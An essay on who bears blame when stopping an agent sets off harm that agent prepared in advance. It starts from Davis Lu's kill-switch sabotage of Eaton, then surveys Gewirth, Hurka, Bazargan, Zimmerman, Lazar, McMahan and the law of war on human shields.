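# Who is to blame when stopping an agent sets off a harm it arranged in advance

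## The question and a court case that fits it

An agent that expects someone to stop it can arrange for harm to follow if it is stopped. For example, a kidnapper may announce that a hostage will die if the police come in, or a commander may set up his headquarters underneath a block of flats. Moral philosophers and writers on the ethics of war disagree about whether someone who stops the agent anyway shares the blame if the harm follows. Criminal courts have had to decide this question in murder cases.

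Davis Lu's case has the same structure but involved no violence. Lu was a software developer at a company with headquarters in Beachwood, Ohio. *Man found guilty of planting infinite loop logic bomb on ex-employer's system* (Cluley, 2025) identified the company as the multinational manufacturer Eaton. A reorganisation in 2018 reduced his duties and his access to company systems, and he began to sabotage those systems. One piece of his code was called "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". (Active Directory is Microsoft software that many companies use to store the list of people who may log in.) The code checked whether Lu's account was still active and would lock out every user if it was not. When the company disabled his account on 9 September 2019, thousands of users around the world lost access.

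Investigators found his malicious code on a development server that, according to Cluley, no other employee had the privileges to use. Lu admitted responsibility to them in October 2019, but he pleaded not guilty. On 7 March 2025 a federal jury in Cleveland convicted him of causing intentional damage to protected computers, which carries up to ten years in prison according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Convicted of Sabotaging his Employer's Computer Systems and Deleting Data*. Salvatore reported in *Coder Who Claimed Evidence 'Ambush' Can't Get New Trial* (2025) that in July a federal judge in Ohio refused a new trial to a software engineer whose description fits Lu. On 21 August 2025 Lu was sentenced to four years in prison, followed by three years of supervised release. Prosecutors put his employer's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

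Prosecutors gave two versions of what happened on 9 September. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, the company placed Lu on leave that day and asked for his laptop. According to *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Ohio, the company terminated him and disabled his credentials. Both offices date the end of his employment to October, which fits leave better than dismissal. In either case, the code responded to his account being disabled, and somebody, presumably an administrator in the IT department, had to disable the account.

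The prosecutors' announcements do not name that administrator or mention a second defendant. The administrator is probably not responsible for anything, but the reason is less obvious than the conclusion, because without the administrator's action those thousands of people would have kept their access that day. The conclusion would need an argument if the administrator had found the code beforehand, known exactly what it would do, and worked for a hospital whose doctors would lose their patients' records.

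The *arranger* is the agent that sets things up so that stopping it will cause harm, here Lu. The *stopper* is the person who stops the arranger and so sets off the harm, here the administrator. The *victims* are the people who suffer the harm. The *arranged harm* is the harm that occurs if, and only if, someone stops the arranger. Only part of the harm Lu caused fits that definition. By 4 August 2019 he had also planted "infinite loops", code that kept starting new tasks without ending the old ones until the servers crashed, whether or not anyone stopped him. The prosecutors' figure for losses covers all his actions, so it overstates the losses from the lockout alone.

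The case is easier than most in one respect, because Eaton both ordered the stop and paid for the damage. A company that accepts a risk to its own business wrongs nobody, or at least nobody outside it. In the hard cases, the harm falls on people who had no say in the decision, such as hostages or the residents of those flats.

### How an arranger can set up the harm

Lu's lockout needed no further action from him. It was a logic bomb, the security term for code that lies dormant until some condition is met. Michael Thomas, an IT manager at the web-hosting company ClickMotive, planted something similar during a weekend of sabotage after the company fired a colleague. The court opinion in Hall Approved's *United States v. Michael Thomas* describes a "time bomb" that would cut off employees' remote access to the network after Thomas resigned. Lu left the last step to his employer, but Thomas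 made his own resignation the trigger, so his case has no stopper and nobody else to blame.

Someone who sets up a mechanism that fires by itself has no later chance to relent, but a kidnapper who has promised to shoot a hostage does. When the police break down the door, he or an accomplice elsewhere must still decide to kill the hostage, and either of them can give up until then. Lawyers and philosophers speak of an *intervening agency* when another person's choice comes between someone's act and the harm. The officers have made a killing more likely, perhaps much more likely, but somebody else did the killing. Much of the disagreement about sieges and ransom demands is over how much that later choice reduces the blame on the people who went in.

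Human shield cases differ because the stopper's own weapon does the harm. The arranger places or keeps people where an attack on him will hit them too. If an air force bombs the headquarters under the flats, the bomb that destroys the headquarters also kills the residents. The arranger needs no machine to injure them, and neither he nor an ally has to make any further choice. This makes shield cases the hardest for anyone who wants to put all the blame on the arranger, although his conduct may be as bad as the kidnapper's or worse.

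Actual events do not always fit one pattern. A bank robber who backs out of the door holding a clerk in front of him is using her as a shield against police bullets, and he may also be threatening to shoot her. If she dies, blame depends heavily on whose bullet killed her.

The patterns also differ in what the stopper is likely to know. Threats and shields are meant to deter, so the arranger has good reason to advertise them. There is no indication in the published accounts that Lu warned anyone about his code. If nobody knew about it, it could only punish the company afterwards, not deter it. But an arranger could announce a self-firing mechanism, and the stopper would then face the same kind of decision as the officers outside the kidnapper's door.

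### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who asks whether the administrator was responsible for the lockout could be asking whether the administrator caused it, deserves blame for it, is guilty of a crime, or owes anyone compensation or repair. The answer can be yes to some of these questions and no to others.

Analysis of causation usually starts with the but-for test. An act is a *but-for cause* of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Disabling the account meets this test, as do writing the code, putting Lu on leave, and hiring him in 2007. Since even the hiring decision qualifies, the test cannot determine who deserves blame. It also cannot distinguish one stopper from another, because arranged harm is by definition harm that would not occur if nobody stopped the arranger, which makes every stopper a but-for cause. The dispute is about what else follows from that.

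Blame requires some fault, which is hard to find in the administrator if they knew nothing of the trap. Companies disable accounts every day, and cutting off an employee on leave is ordinary caution. The company's knowledge is less clear, and how much any ignorance excuses it depends partly on whether that ignorance was reasonable. The 2021 indictment, as summarised by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Ohio, in *Software developer charged with damaging the computer system of a Cleveland company*, alleged that the company investigated the August crash and found unauthorised code on a server, along with more code that deleted files from user profiles. The summary gives no date for either discovery and does not mention the kill switch. The company may therefore already have suspected Lu when it disabled his account, and one might expect people who suspect a saboteur to look for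 traps before acting against him. But it could have suspected sabotage without knowing that disabling one particular account would affect everyone else's.

The charge against Lu matches section 1030(a)(5)(A) of title 18 of the US Code, part of the federal computer-crime statute. According to the text on govinfo, the US government's publications site, the provision applies to a person who knowingly causes the transmission of a program, code or command and, as a result, "intentionally causes damage without authorization". An administrator who disables an account may well transmit a command, and in this case damage resulted. Permission to disable accounts would not obviously be a defence. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), Thomas challenged his conviction on the "without authorization" requirement, and the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit upheld it. According to Justia's summary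 of the case, the court took the phrase to mean without permission for the particular act of damage. Presumably nobody at Eaton gave the administrator permission to lock out thousands of colleagues. An unsuspecting administrator is still not guilty under the provision, because it requires the damage to be intentional.

Compensation is separate from punishment, and American courts treat it that way. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Restitution Case Law* (2017) summarises a 2016 case in which a defendant named Nacchio wanted to subtract the money he had forfeited to the government from the restitution he owed. The court refused because restitution compensates the victim, whereas forfeiture punishes the wrongdoer. The judge in Lu's case likewise set the prison term in August 2025 and left restitution for a later date. Someone who did nothing wrong can also owe compensation. Suppose Eaton had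 promised a customer a delivery for 10 September and the lockout made it late. Eaton might owe the customer money under the contract, even though neither Eaton nor its administrator was at fault. The administrator would not owe the customer anything, because only Eaton had made the promise.

An administrator who knew nothing of the switch is therefore a cause of the lockout but is not responsible for it in any of the other ways. Lu is responsible in every way except perhaps the last, where the amount was still undecided at his sentencing. His guilt does not by itself clear anyone else. It would do so only under the *fixed-sum assumption* that each harm carries a set amount of responsibility, so that more for one person means less for another.

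### When the stopper knows

Suppose the administrator had found the switch on 8 September, failed to disarm it, and told the company, which decided to cut Lu off anyway. The lockout would still have been a *side effect*, meaning a result of an act that is neither the act's purpose nor a means to it. This is because if the switch had failed, Lu would still have been off the network and the company would have had everything it wanted. Likewise, the air force gains nothing from the deaths of the people in the flats.

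Under most moral theories, a foreseen side effect counts against an act, but less than an intended harm does. *Proportionality* requires that the harm an act does to innocent people not be excessive in relation to the good it achieves. Keeping a saboteur away from a manufacturer's servers is probably worth a day of failed logins. The judgement is much harder for a hospital that would lose its drug charts for a day. The hospital also has to decide whether to give the harm to its patients full weight, or less because the saboteur contrived it.

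A stopper who gets that judgement right can claim a *justification*, a reason that makes an act right or lawful. An *excuse* is weaker, because it accepts that the act was wrong and removes only the blame. If the hospital's administrator rightly concludes that the saboteur is about to do something worse, and cuts him off knowing that patients will lose their charts, the administrator is justified. If the administrator cuts him off because a trusted colleague checked the code and wrongly said it was harmless, the patients have lost their charts without sufficient reason, and the administrator has at most an excuse.

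Philosophers and courts have given four main answers to what a stopper is responsible for. The first is that only the arranger is to blame, because the arranger made an otherwise proper act harmful. The second, which is much stricter, is that a stopper who knowingly sets off a harm is fully responsible for it, whoever prepared it. The third, between these two, is that the stopper bears a reduced share of the responsibility, because someone else wrongfully arranged the harm. The fourth, which is closest to the approach of the English and Californian courts, is that blame depends on the quality of the stopper's decision, so a stopper who responded reasonably to what the arranger was doing is not to blame.

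## The view that only the person who arranged the harm is to blame

During the Vietnam War, Viet Cong guerrillas hid among the peasantry, and American fire aimed at them also killed villagers. In 1968, the American theologian Paul Ramsey blamed the guerrillas for those deaths. Hurka's *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) quotes him as assigning them "the onus for having placed multitudes of peasants within range". Ramsey thought that concluding otherwise would be like giving an enemy immunity from nuclear attack for shrewdly building its missile bases in the middle of its cities.

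In 1981 William V. O'Brien, another American writer on just war, similarly assigned "the major responsibility" for civilian losses to the Communist forces that had turned towns into battlefields. "Major" leaves some responsibility with others, so O'Brien did not quite blame the arranger alone. An American artillery commander came closer to doing so in 2003, when his battalion was firing on Nasiriyah after Iraqi forces had retreated into the city. According to a newspaper report that Hurka cites, the commander held the Iraqi soldiers who had drawn the marines there responsible for any civilian deaths.

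This view is appealing because shelling a guerrilla camp would have harmed no villagers if the camp had been in an empty forest. Anyone who uses civilians as cover is also counting on the enemy's reluctance to kill them, and blaming the enemy as well seems to reward the tactic. Ordinary self-defence supports the view too. Hurka imagines a person who fights off an attacker, causing him to vent his frustration on weaker victims. Few people would say that the first person should have submitted, and many would say that the attacker alone is responsible for the later attacks.

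### Gewirth's argument

Ramsey's remark about missile bases is an analogy, but Alan Gewirth, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, gave a full argument in "Are There Any Absolute Rights?" (1981), which Nino reprinted in *Rights* (1992). Gewirth asked whether any right is so strong that nothing may override it, not even a catastrophe. The usual argument against such rights is that if respecting a right would lead to a disaster, and the disaster ought not to happen, then nobody ought to respect the right in those circumstances. Gewirth pointed out that an argument of the same form supports such rights. If violating a right would be an unspeakable evil, and such evil ought not to happen, then everyone ought always to respect the right. He then built a case in which the two arguments conflict.

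In Gewirth's example, political extremists have proved that they have nuclear weapons. They threaten to destroy a large city unless Abrams, a young lawyer who lives there, publicly tortures his mother to death. The threat is credible because they have already murdered several prominent residents. Gewirth held that Abrams must refuse, because torturing her would be an extreme violation of the principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means to other people's well-being.

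The city's thousands of residents also have rights to life. They could complain that Abrams, by refusing, becomes partly responsible for their deaths and so violates thousands of rights to respect one. Gewirth therefore had to show that Abrams is not responsible for those deaths, and he found the usual arguments for this inadequate.

Many philosophers would say that Abrams does not intend the residents' deaths and only foresees them as a side effect. Gewirth answered with the example of manufacturers who put carcinogenic additives in food. They intend only to sell food, but they are still responsible for the resulting deaths, because they have good reason to expect them and they control the causes. Another common argument is that Abrams would be killing his mother but only letting the residents die. Gewirth replied that letting people die can also be culpable, since anyone who can save a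 drowning man by throwing him a rope has a duty to do so. He also thought it was not enough to say that respect for persons comes before avoiding bad consequences, because allowing thousands of people to die when one could prevent it may itself be a failure to respect them.

Gewirth argued that "the principle of the intervening action" clears Abrams. Suppose that A does something, or fails to do something, and C later suffers a harm causally connected with it. Under the principle, A is not morally responsible for the harm if a third person, B, acts in between, knowing the relevant circumstances and either intending the harm or producing it recklessly. Gewirth's reason was that B's action is the more direct cause and, unlike A's, is sufficient for the harm as it actually happens. Abrams's refusal kills nobody unless the terrorists go on to use their weapons, so the terrorists are causally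 and morally responsible for the deaths. Gewirth applied the same reasoning to Martin Luther King Jr., whose critics repeatedly told him that his demonstrations made him responsible for the riots and deaths that followed. Gewirth instead held the opponents who intervened responsible.

If B's choice is what clears A, it makes no difference whether A acted or stood by, or whether A foresaw the harm. The argument could then also apply outside Gewirth's example, in which Abrams does not stop anybody and only refuses an order. Police officers who storm a building do act, and they may be nearly certain that the kidnapper will shoot his hostage, but his decision to shoot still comes between their act and the death. The principle does not cover a lockout like Lu's, because nobody made a choice after the administrator's.

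Gewirth also argued that Abrams's refusal is justified even though the bombing and the deaths it causes are not. The residents keep their rights to life, and it is the terrorists who violate those rights.

### The argument from control

Gewirth quoted the British philosopher Philippa Foot on cases of this sort. Foot observed that if Abrams had a duty to kill his mother to save the city, then anyone could get us to do what we think wrong merely by threatening to do something worse himself.

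Foot was writing about obedience, but the same complaint applies to blame. If someone who stops a wrongdoer shares the blame for whatever harm the wrongdoer arranged in response, a kidnapper can make the police guilty of a murder by threatening to commit one if they stop him. He could make any innocent person guilty in the same way, and could make that person guiltier by taking more hostages. That seems intolerable, because most people think that guilt depends on a person's own conduct and that nobody else can impose it.

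This argument is effective against a theory on which the stopper is guilty whatever he does, but less so against one on which he is guilty only if he chooses badly. Wrongdoers often create new duties for other people. If someone pushes a stranger into a river, a passer-by with a rope has a duty to throw it and is to blame if he walks on. The pusher has put him in a position where he can incur guilt, but he can avoid it by throwing the rope. Likewise, a kidnapper can force the police to decide whether storming the building is worth the danger to the hostages. The police are not guilty merely because they face that decision, and they may never be if they make it well.

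Foot's point also matters in practice. If threats work, people will make more of them, and if civilians protect missile bases, commanders will build missile bases among civilians. Gewirth added that terrorists who make such threats cannot be trusted to keep their word, and that giving in would lead to further demands. These are good reasons to resist, but they concern consequences, and someone who thought Abrams fully responsible for the city could accept all of them. They are also a matter of degree, since discouraging future kidnappers may justify some risk to the present hostages without justifying every risk.

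### Trivial demands and nuclear war

Jerrold Levinson replied to Gewirth in the same journal, *The Philosophical Quarterly*, in 1982. Later that year Gewirth published a rejoinder, and its title, *There are absolute rights* (1982), shows that he had not changed his mind.

Michael Green's notes for a philosophy course, *Gewirth's absolutism* (2007), test the principle with a much less serious demand. Suppose the terrorists will destroy the city unless Abrams breaks a promise to meet a friend for lunch. He keeps the promise, and they destroy the city. Their action intervenes as before, so under the principle Abrams has no moral responsibility for the deaths. That is very hard to believe, because he could have saved thousands of people by breaking the promise.

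Gewirth anticipated part of this. He wrote that if someone threatens to kill hostages unless we break a promise to do something relatively unimportant, we should obviously break it, because life is more necessary to people than a kept promise. This advice is right, but it is hard to reconcile with the principle. If Abrams ought to miss lunch to save the residents, then their deaths count in his decision even though the terrorists would cause them. They must then also count when the terrorists demand his mother's torture, and he is right to refuse because the torture is horrific. The intervening action matters much less than Gewirth supposed.

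Gewirth might limit his principle to cases in which meeting the demand would violate somebody's rights. According to class notes from Pomona College, that limit would need a justification. If the principle is wrong about responsibility when no rights are at stake, there must be some reason to trust it when they are. The limit would also leave some bad results. An arms dealer who sells a rifle to a customer who has just named the person he plans to shoot seems to share the blame for the murder. But under the principle as Gewirth stated it, the dealer is not to blame, because the murderer acts after the sale and knows what he is doing.

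Hurka's counterexample is the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. He thinks NATO had a just cause for war, but most people would still condemn a military defence of the country because it could have started a global nuclear war. If another person's wrongful choice always removed all our responsibility for the harm that followed, NATO's decision to go to war would have been unobjectionable even if it knew that nuclear war would result. The Soviet leaders would have been responsible for everything their response destroyed.

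Hurka concluded from this that all the harm that follows from resistance to a just war would be the enemy's responsibility, since any enemy who resists such a war acts wrongly. Proportionality would then no longer rule out any war with a just cause. Some writers have come close to accepting this. Hurka cites Paul Christopher's reply to the charge that the Gulf War of 1991 was disproportionate because it killed 40,000 Iraqi soldiers. Christopher held the Iraqi government responsible, since it could have ended the war at any time by complying with the United Nations Security Council.

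NATO's position in 1968 also differs from Abrams's in a way that weakens Gewirth's argument as a defence of stoppers. Abrams could save the city only by committing an atrocity, whereas NATO could avoid a nuclear war by staying out of Czechoslovakia. Most stoppers are more like NATO. Police officers who hold back from a siege may let a kidnapper escape, which is bad, but they don't have to torture anyone. Much of the conviction that Abrams must refuse comes from the atrocity he would otherwise have to commit, so it does not carry over to people who have a decent alternative.

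### A million deaths that do not count

Bazargan (2012), in *Proportionality, Territorial Occupation, and Enabled Terrorism*, examined the same view as a rule for deciding whether to go to war. He discussed "enabled" harm, which the enemy will commit, against our will, if and only if we fight them. One of his examples is NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia. The alliance's commander, General Wesley Clark, later wrote that he had warned the US secretary of state beforehand that Serb forces would almost certainly respond by attacking civilians, and that NATO could not prevent it. Bazargan used the term "Permissive View" for the position that the proportionality calculation should leave out such harms entirely.

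He also set out a possible argument for it. The first premise is that a harm counts in our calculation only if we are causally responsible for it. The second is that nothing outside a fully autonomous person causally determines what that person does. It follows that we do not cause the harm the enemy freely chooses to do, so that harm does not count against our war.

Bazargan objects that the Permissive View would allow us to enable millions of deaths in pursuit of any just aim, however minor, and would sometimes even require us to. Suppose we can save ten innocent people either by killing one innocent person or by enabling somebody else to kill a million. The requirement of necessity forbids us to do more harm than we need to, and under the Permissive View it applies only to harm that counts as ours. The million deaths would count as the killer's, so we would be obliged to enable them rather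 than kill one person ourselves.

This refutes the Permissive View, but not everyone who puts all the blame on the arranger. Gewirth's principle is about moral responsibility, and it leads to the million deaths only when combined with the first premise, that a harm for which we are not responsible should not count when we decide what to do. A defender of Gewirth could drop that premise and say that we should prevent the million deaths by choosing the other method, even though the killers would bear all the blame for them. That position is coherent, but it gives up most of what made the view useful to Ramsey and the commander at Nasiriyah, because soldiers could no longer dismiss the question of civilian deaths by pointing out whose fault they were.

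### When the arranger chose first

The principle has another weakness, which matters especially for human shields. It clears the person who acts earlier of blame because someone else later makes a knowing choice, but that later choice is not always the arranger's.

In one version of the case in the Pomona College notes, Abrams gives in and knowingly and intentionally tortures his mother to death. Because his act comes between the terrorists' threat and her death, the principle implies that he is wholly responsible and that the terrorists, who forced the choice on him, bear no responsibility. The guerrillas in the village are in much the same position as these terrorists, since they first choose to hide among the villagers and the army then chooses to open fire.

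| Case | Earlier act | Later, knowing act | Whom the principle clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrams refuses | His refusal | The terrorists destroy the city | Abrams |
| Abrams obeys | The terrorists' threat | Abrams tortures his mother to death | The terrorists |
| Police storm a building | The assault | The kidnapper shoots the hostage | The police |
| Army shells a village | The guerrillas hide among villagers | The army fires, reckless about the villagers | The guerrillas |

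If the army is not reckless, the result depends on what "intended" means in the principle. Gewirth sometimes used the word to include harm that a person foresees and accepts. With that meaning, the principle clears the guerrillas of blame even if the army attacks carefully. If the word covers only harm that the army aims at, the principle clears neither side when the attack is careful. The principle does not support Ramsey with either meaning.

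Ramsey needs a different rule, perhaps that all the blame belongs to whoever wrongfully created the situation. But then Abrams could torture his mother to death and all the blame would fall on the terrorists, which Gewirth would have found monstrous. Both rules go wrong by assigning all the blame to one party. If Abrams obeys, it is natural to say that the terrorists are fully to blame for what they made him do and that he is also to blame for doing it, though perhaps much less. Only the fixed-sum assumption would rule this out, and Bazargan rejects it. In his view, insurgents who massacre civilians after an invasion are no less responsible if the invader has to count those deaths too, and the same deaths can appear in both sides' calculations.

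### What the stopper still owes the victims

Even if all these objections are right, the terrorists, the guerrillas and the Soviet leaders of 1968 remain fully to blame. The objections are to the further claim that the stopper may ignore the victims, which Gewirth himself did not make. He contrasted an "abstract" absolutist, who cares only about not doing wrong himself, with a "concrete" absolutist, who will not violate the right but is deeply concerned about everyone else. A concrete absolutist in Abrams's place would want the authorities to negotiate with the terrorists while searching hard for them. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) interprets him as holding that Abrams should still refuse if all that failed.

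The law of war also separates the two questions. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids using civilians as shields, and it states that one side's violations do not release the other from its obligations.

First Things' *Jus in Bello? continued* summarises the theologian Daniel Bell's reply to Ramsey. Bell agrees that people who use human shields are responsible for the shields' deaths, and he allows that they may be more blameworthy than the soldiers who do the killing, but he denies that this relaxes the soldiers' duties. He thinks soldiers must be more careful than usual, which may mean sending infantry instead of tanks, or using a sniper instead of a grenade. This also answers Ramsey's complaint about immunity, because soldiers may still attack the enemy in any way that discriminates between him and the people around him. If no such attack is possible yet, they may have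 to wait until one is. According to First Things, Bell's rule is unpopular because it puts more of one's own troops in danger.

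## The view that whoever knowingly sets off a harm answers for it in full

During its 2014 offensive in Gaza, Israel alleged that Hamas was using civilians as human shields by storing military supplies near homes, tunnelling under mosques and firing from positions close to civilian buildings. Some people concluded that Hamas, not the Israeli army, was responsible for the civilians' deaths. The philosopher Seth Lazar rejected that conclusion in Boston Review without disputing the allegation. He argued that even if Hamas was fully responsible for the deaths, Israel could be fully responsible too. Criminal law already allows for this, since otherwise the state could not try more than one person for the same murder.

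People who hold this view think that the arranger's guilt does not reduce the responsibility of a stopper who knows what will happen. They also think that the stopper must give the victims' lives full weight when deciding whether to go ahead. This does not imply that the stopper must always hold back, or is always to blame for going ahead, but on this view a stopper who goes ahead must be able to justify all of the harm.

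### The fixed-sum assumption

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued against the fixed-sum assumption in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985). He noticed that when we speak of people sharing responsibility, we seem to imagine them dividing a pie. He agreed that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, but he denied that anyone's responsibility shrinks merely because others are responsible too. The fixed-sum assumption is common in everyday speech. People talk of shifting or apportioning responsibility, and they often call one side "fully responsible" for a war to mean that the other side is not responsible at all.

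On Zimmerman's view, how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them. Other people can affect this by changing those facts. If someone drugs a man and makes him uncontrollably violent, the man is not responsible for the injuries he inflicts, because he had no control over what he did. The same would be true if an illness had caused the outburst. Likewise, an arranger who hides his trap reduces the stopper's responsibility by keeping the stopper ignorant, but the arranger's guilt does not reduce it any further.

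In 2021 another philosopher developed Zimmerman's position by distinguishing three dimensions of responsibility:

- The causal dimension is how much the person's act contributed to the outcome.
- The agential dimension is how far the person acted freely. A kleptomaniac who steals compulsively is not responsible for the owner's loss.
- The epistemic dimension is how far the person could have foreseen the outcome. Someone who walks a dog on a bright day is not responsible if lightning kills it.

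A stopper who knows about the arrangement and decides freely has no excuse on the agential or epistemic dimension. Any reduction in blame would have to come from the causal dimension, and three imaginary shootings show how that might happen. In One Assassin, A shoots V, who dies. In Two Assassins, A and B shoot V at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. In Hardy Victim, A and B again shoot V, but V is so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him.

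Two Assassins is a counterexample to the fixed-sum assumption. A does exactly what he did when he was alone, with the same intention, and his bullet is just as deadly. If the amount of responsibility for V's death were fixed, A would now have less of it, so a murderer could reduce his responsibility by bringing an accomplice.

The Hardy Victim case is less clear. Zimmerman thought that A was no less responsible in this case, because every fatal shot depends on other conditions, such as the victim's not wearing a bulletproof vest, and it does not matter if one of those conditions is somebody else's shot. According to the 2021 account, A is less responsible here, because his bullet was only part of what killed V. Even so, B's guilt is irrelevant, since A's responsibility would be the same if the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself.

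The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a formula in 2004 that gives different results. They defined a person's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to reach a situation in which the outcome depends on that person's act. If a motion passes by 5 votes to 4, the result already depends on each vote in the majority, so N is 0 and each majority voter has a degree of 1. If it passes by 9 to 0, four other people would have to switch sides before the result depended on any single vote, so each voter has a degree of 1/5.

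| Case | Zimmerman | The 2021 account | Chockler and Halpern's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Assassin | A is fully responsible | A is fully responsible | 1 |
| Two Assassins | A is fully responsible | A is fully responsible | 1/2 |
| Hardy Victim | A is fully responsible | A is partly responsible | 1 |

The formula is meant to reflect the idea that responsibility is more diffuse when more people are involved, but it does not do so consistently. On that idea, responsibility should be more diffuse when a motion passes by 100 votes to 99 than when one person carries it by 1 to 0, yet the formula gives every winning voter a degree of 1 in both cases. The formula may simply be the fixed-sum assumption in mathematical form. In any case, it does not reduce a stopper's responsibility, because every stopper is a but-for cause of the arranged harm, so N is 0 and the stopper's degree of responsibility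 is 1.

The assumption is more plausible for compensation. A victim's loss has a definite size, and most people think the payments should add up to it, so if one wrongdoer pays more, another can pay less. This may be part of why people find it natural to think of blame the same way.

### Responding to somebody else's plot

The two assassins act independently, whereas a stopper responds to a situation that somebody else has created. A version of the trolley problem is closer to the stopper's position. A runaway trolley is heading towards ten people, and B switches it to another track, where it kills only V. A had set the trolley going because she wanted V dead, could not get at him directly, and knew that B would save the ten.

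On the 2021 account, B is responsible for V's death whether A plotted it or the trolley ran away by accident. If A plotted it, she is responsible too, and perhaps more so than B, because she intended it. Philosophers often say instead that the plot shifts the responsibility from B to A. But in both versions B switches the trolley because he knows that ten people will die unless he acts. If the plot clears him, he should be equally clear when the trolley ran away by accident, even though there is then nobody to whom his responsibility could have shifted.

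If A instead hypnotises B into pulling the switch, B is not responsible at all, because he is not responding to any reason. Some real threats may fall in between, if they frighten a person so badly that he acts almost on impulse. A police commander who spends several hours deciding whether to storm a building is not in that state.

Being responsible for a death does not always mean deserving blame for it. Suppose the operator of a trolley network, fully informed and in control of herself, diverts a trolley from a hundred people towards one. She is responsible for that person's death, but she deserves praise because she did the right thing and it was very hard to do. An air force can also be fully responsible for killing the people who live above a headquarters and still have been right to bomb it. Whether it deserves blame depends on what it owed those people and whether it had a good enough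 reason to kill them.

The 2021 account concedes one point to Gewirth, who held that a later, knowing choice clears the person who acted earlier. Suppose A plants a bomb outside V's house and lights the fuse, which goes out, and B, another enemy of V's, happens to pass by and relights it. A seems much less responsible for V's death than if the bomb had gone off as planned. But he seems less responsible in the same way if lightning relights the fuse. His responsibility is reduced because lighting the fuse was not enough to kill V, and B's guilt makes no difference. Similarly, police officers who storm a building may be less than fully responsible if the kidnapper then shoots his hostage, because the assault alone would not have killed anyone.

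This concession is hard to extend to human shields. To decide whether an act was enough to cause a harm, we have to treat some facts as background, and according to the 2021 account these are usually facts that are normal or proper. It is neither normal nor proper for guerrillas to hide among villagers, so the army could argue that their hiding was a second cause of the villagers' deaths, like the second bullet in Hardy Victim, and that the shelling was only part of what killed them. But a flood that drives villagers into a guerrilla camp is not normal either, and few people would say that soldiers could therefore worry less about killing those villagers.

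### The weight of the victims' lives

Lazar's main argument is that innocent people's lives count in the proportionality calculation because they have a right to life, which a third party's wrongdoing cannot weaken. The residents of the flats have done nothing to lose any of their protection, and they don't lose any when a commander moves in downstairs. Lazar would also give hostages' lives full weight, though he thinks the case for discounting lives is even weaker for shields.

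He adds that any side claiming a just cause must believe that its enemy is partly responsible for all the civilian deaths in the war, since none would have happened if the enemy had not given it cause to fight. If the enemy's responsibility justified a discount, the discount would apply to every civilian and not only to shields. This argument is less persuasive than the one from rights, because someone who favours a discount could reply that putting a particular family in the line of fire makes the enemy more responsible for their deaths than starting the war does, and that the discount should vary with the enemy's responsibility.

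If shields count in full, an aggressor can sometimes protect himself by using enough of them. Jeff McMahan accepts this in *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors*. He imagines someone who can save herself from a murderer only by doing something that will also kill five innocent bystanders. He thinks this would be disproportionate, so she must let herself be killed. He also considers the worry that an aggressor could make resistance disproportionate by filling his army with enough conscripts, perhaps including children. He replies that this is "not an objection but a fact that we must accept", and says the same of an aggressor who uses enough innocent shields.

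Ramsey found that result intolerable, but the view still allows many attacks on shielded targets. McMahan's *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law* describes the lesser-evil justification. On the most common view of it, harming an innocent person as a side effect of preventing harm to others can be permissible, but only if the harm prevented is substantially greater. Suppose the commander under the flats is about to fire a missile that will kill thousands of people, and bombing him will kill thirty residents. The air force can count all thirty deaths in full and still be justified in bombing him. It would not be justified if destroying the headquarters would save only a few lives.

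### The law of war on human shields

The law of war treats the two sides' conduct in much the same way. Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I bans the use of human shields, and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes using them a war crime. Article 51(8) keeps the attacker's obligations in force when the defender breaks the ban, expressly including the obligation to take precautions when attacking.

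In *Chained to cannons or wearing targets on their t-shirts* (*International Review of the Red Cross*, December 2008), Bouchié de Belle concluded that a commander attacking a shielded target must apply the same proportionality test as for any other attack, weighing the expected harm to civilians against the concrete and direct military advantage. A target might be important enough to justify an attack if five people are shielding it but not if five hundred are. Like McMahan, she accepted that a defender can therefore protect a target by placing enough human shields around it.

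Bouchié de Belle also rejected the opposite position, which she attributed to the jurist Eric David, that an attacker should not strike a shielded target at all. That rule would protect shields better than other civilians, and the law does not rank civilians in that way. Under the Protocol, a shield therefore has exactly as much weight as a passer-by, as Lazar also holds.

The United States signed the Protocol but has never ratified it. In the first edition of its Law of War Manual, in June 2015, the Department of Defense took the very different position that harm to human shields would not make an attack unlawful under the proportionality rule. The law professor Adil Haque criticised the edition ten days later in Just Security's *The Defense Department’s Indefensible Position on Killing Human Shields*. He pointed out that this exception covered people forced to act as shields as well as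 volunteers. As recently as 2013, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had applied the ordinary proportionality test to involuntary shields.

The Department argued that a party using shields "assumes responsibility for their injury". Haque agreed that such a party is responsible, but he saw no reason to conclude that the attacker is not, and without the fixed-sum assumption there is none. The Department also objected that counting shields would allow a defender to increase the attacker's legal obligations by breaking the law. Haque replied that the obligations do not increase, because the attacker has the ordinary duty not to harm civilians excessively whenever a defender places soldiers near them, for whatever reason.

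Haque's main example is a target that an army can strike from either of two directions. An attack from the north will kill 10 passers-by, and an attack from the south will kill 20 people whom the enemy has forced to act as shields. If the target has little value, the 2015 rule could forbid the attack from the north and allow the one from the south. Neither group has forfeited its rights, so it is very hard to see how only the attack that kills twice as many people could be lawful.

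The Department revised the manual in December 2016 and deleted its most troublesome paragraph. In Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense’s Law of War Manual*, Haque read the new text to mean that harm to shields can make an attack unlawful and that involuntary shields keep their ordinary protection. But he wished the Department had stated the position of involuntary shields explicitly. The new text also allows commanders to consider the defender's responsibility when the shields are volunteers, which Haque considered another form of the same mistake. He added that attackers can rarely tell who has volunteered.

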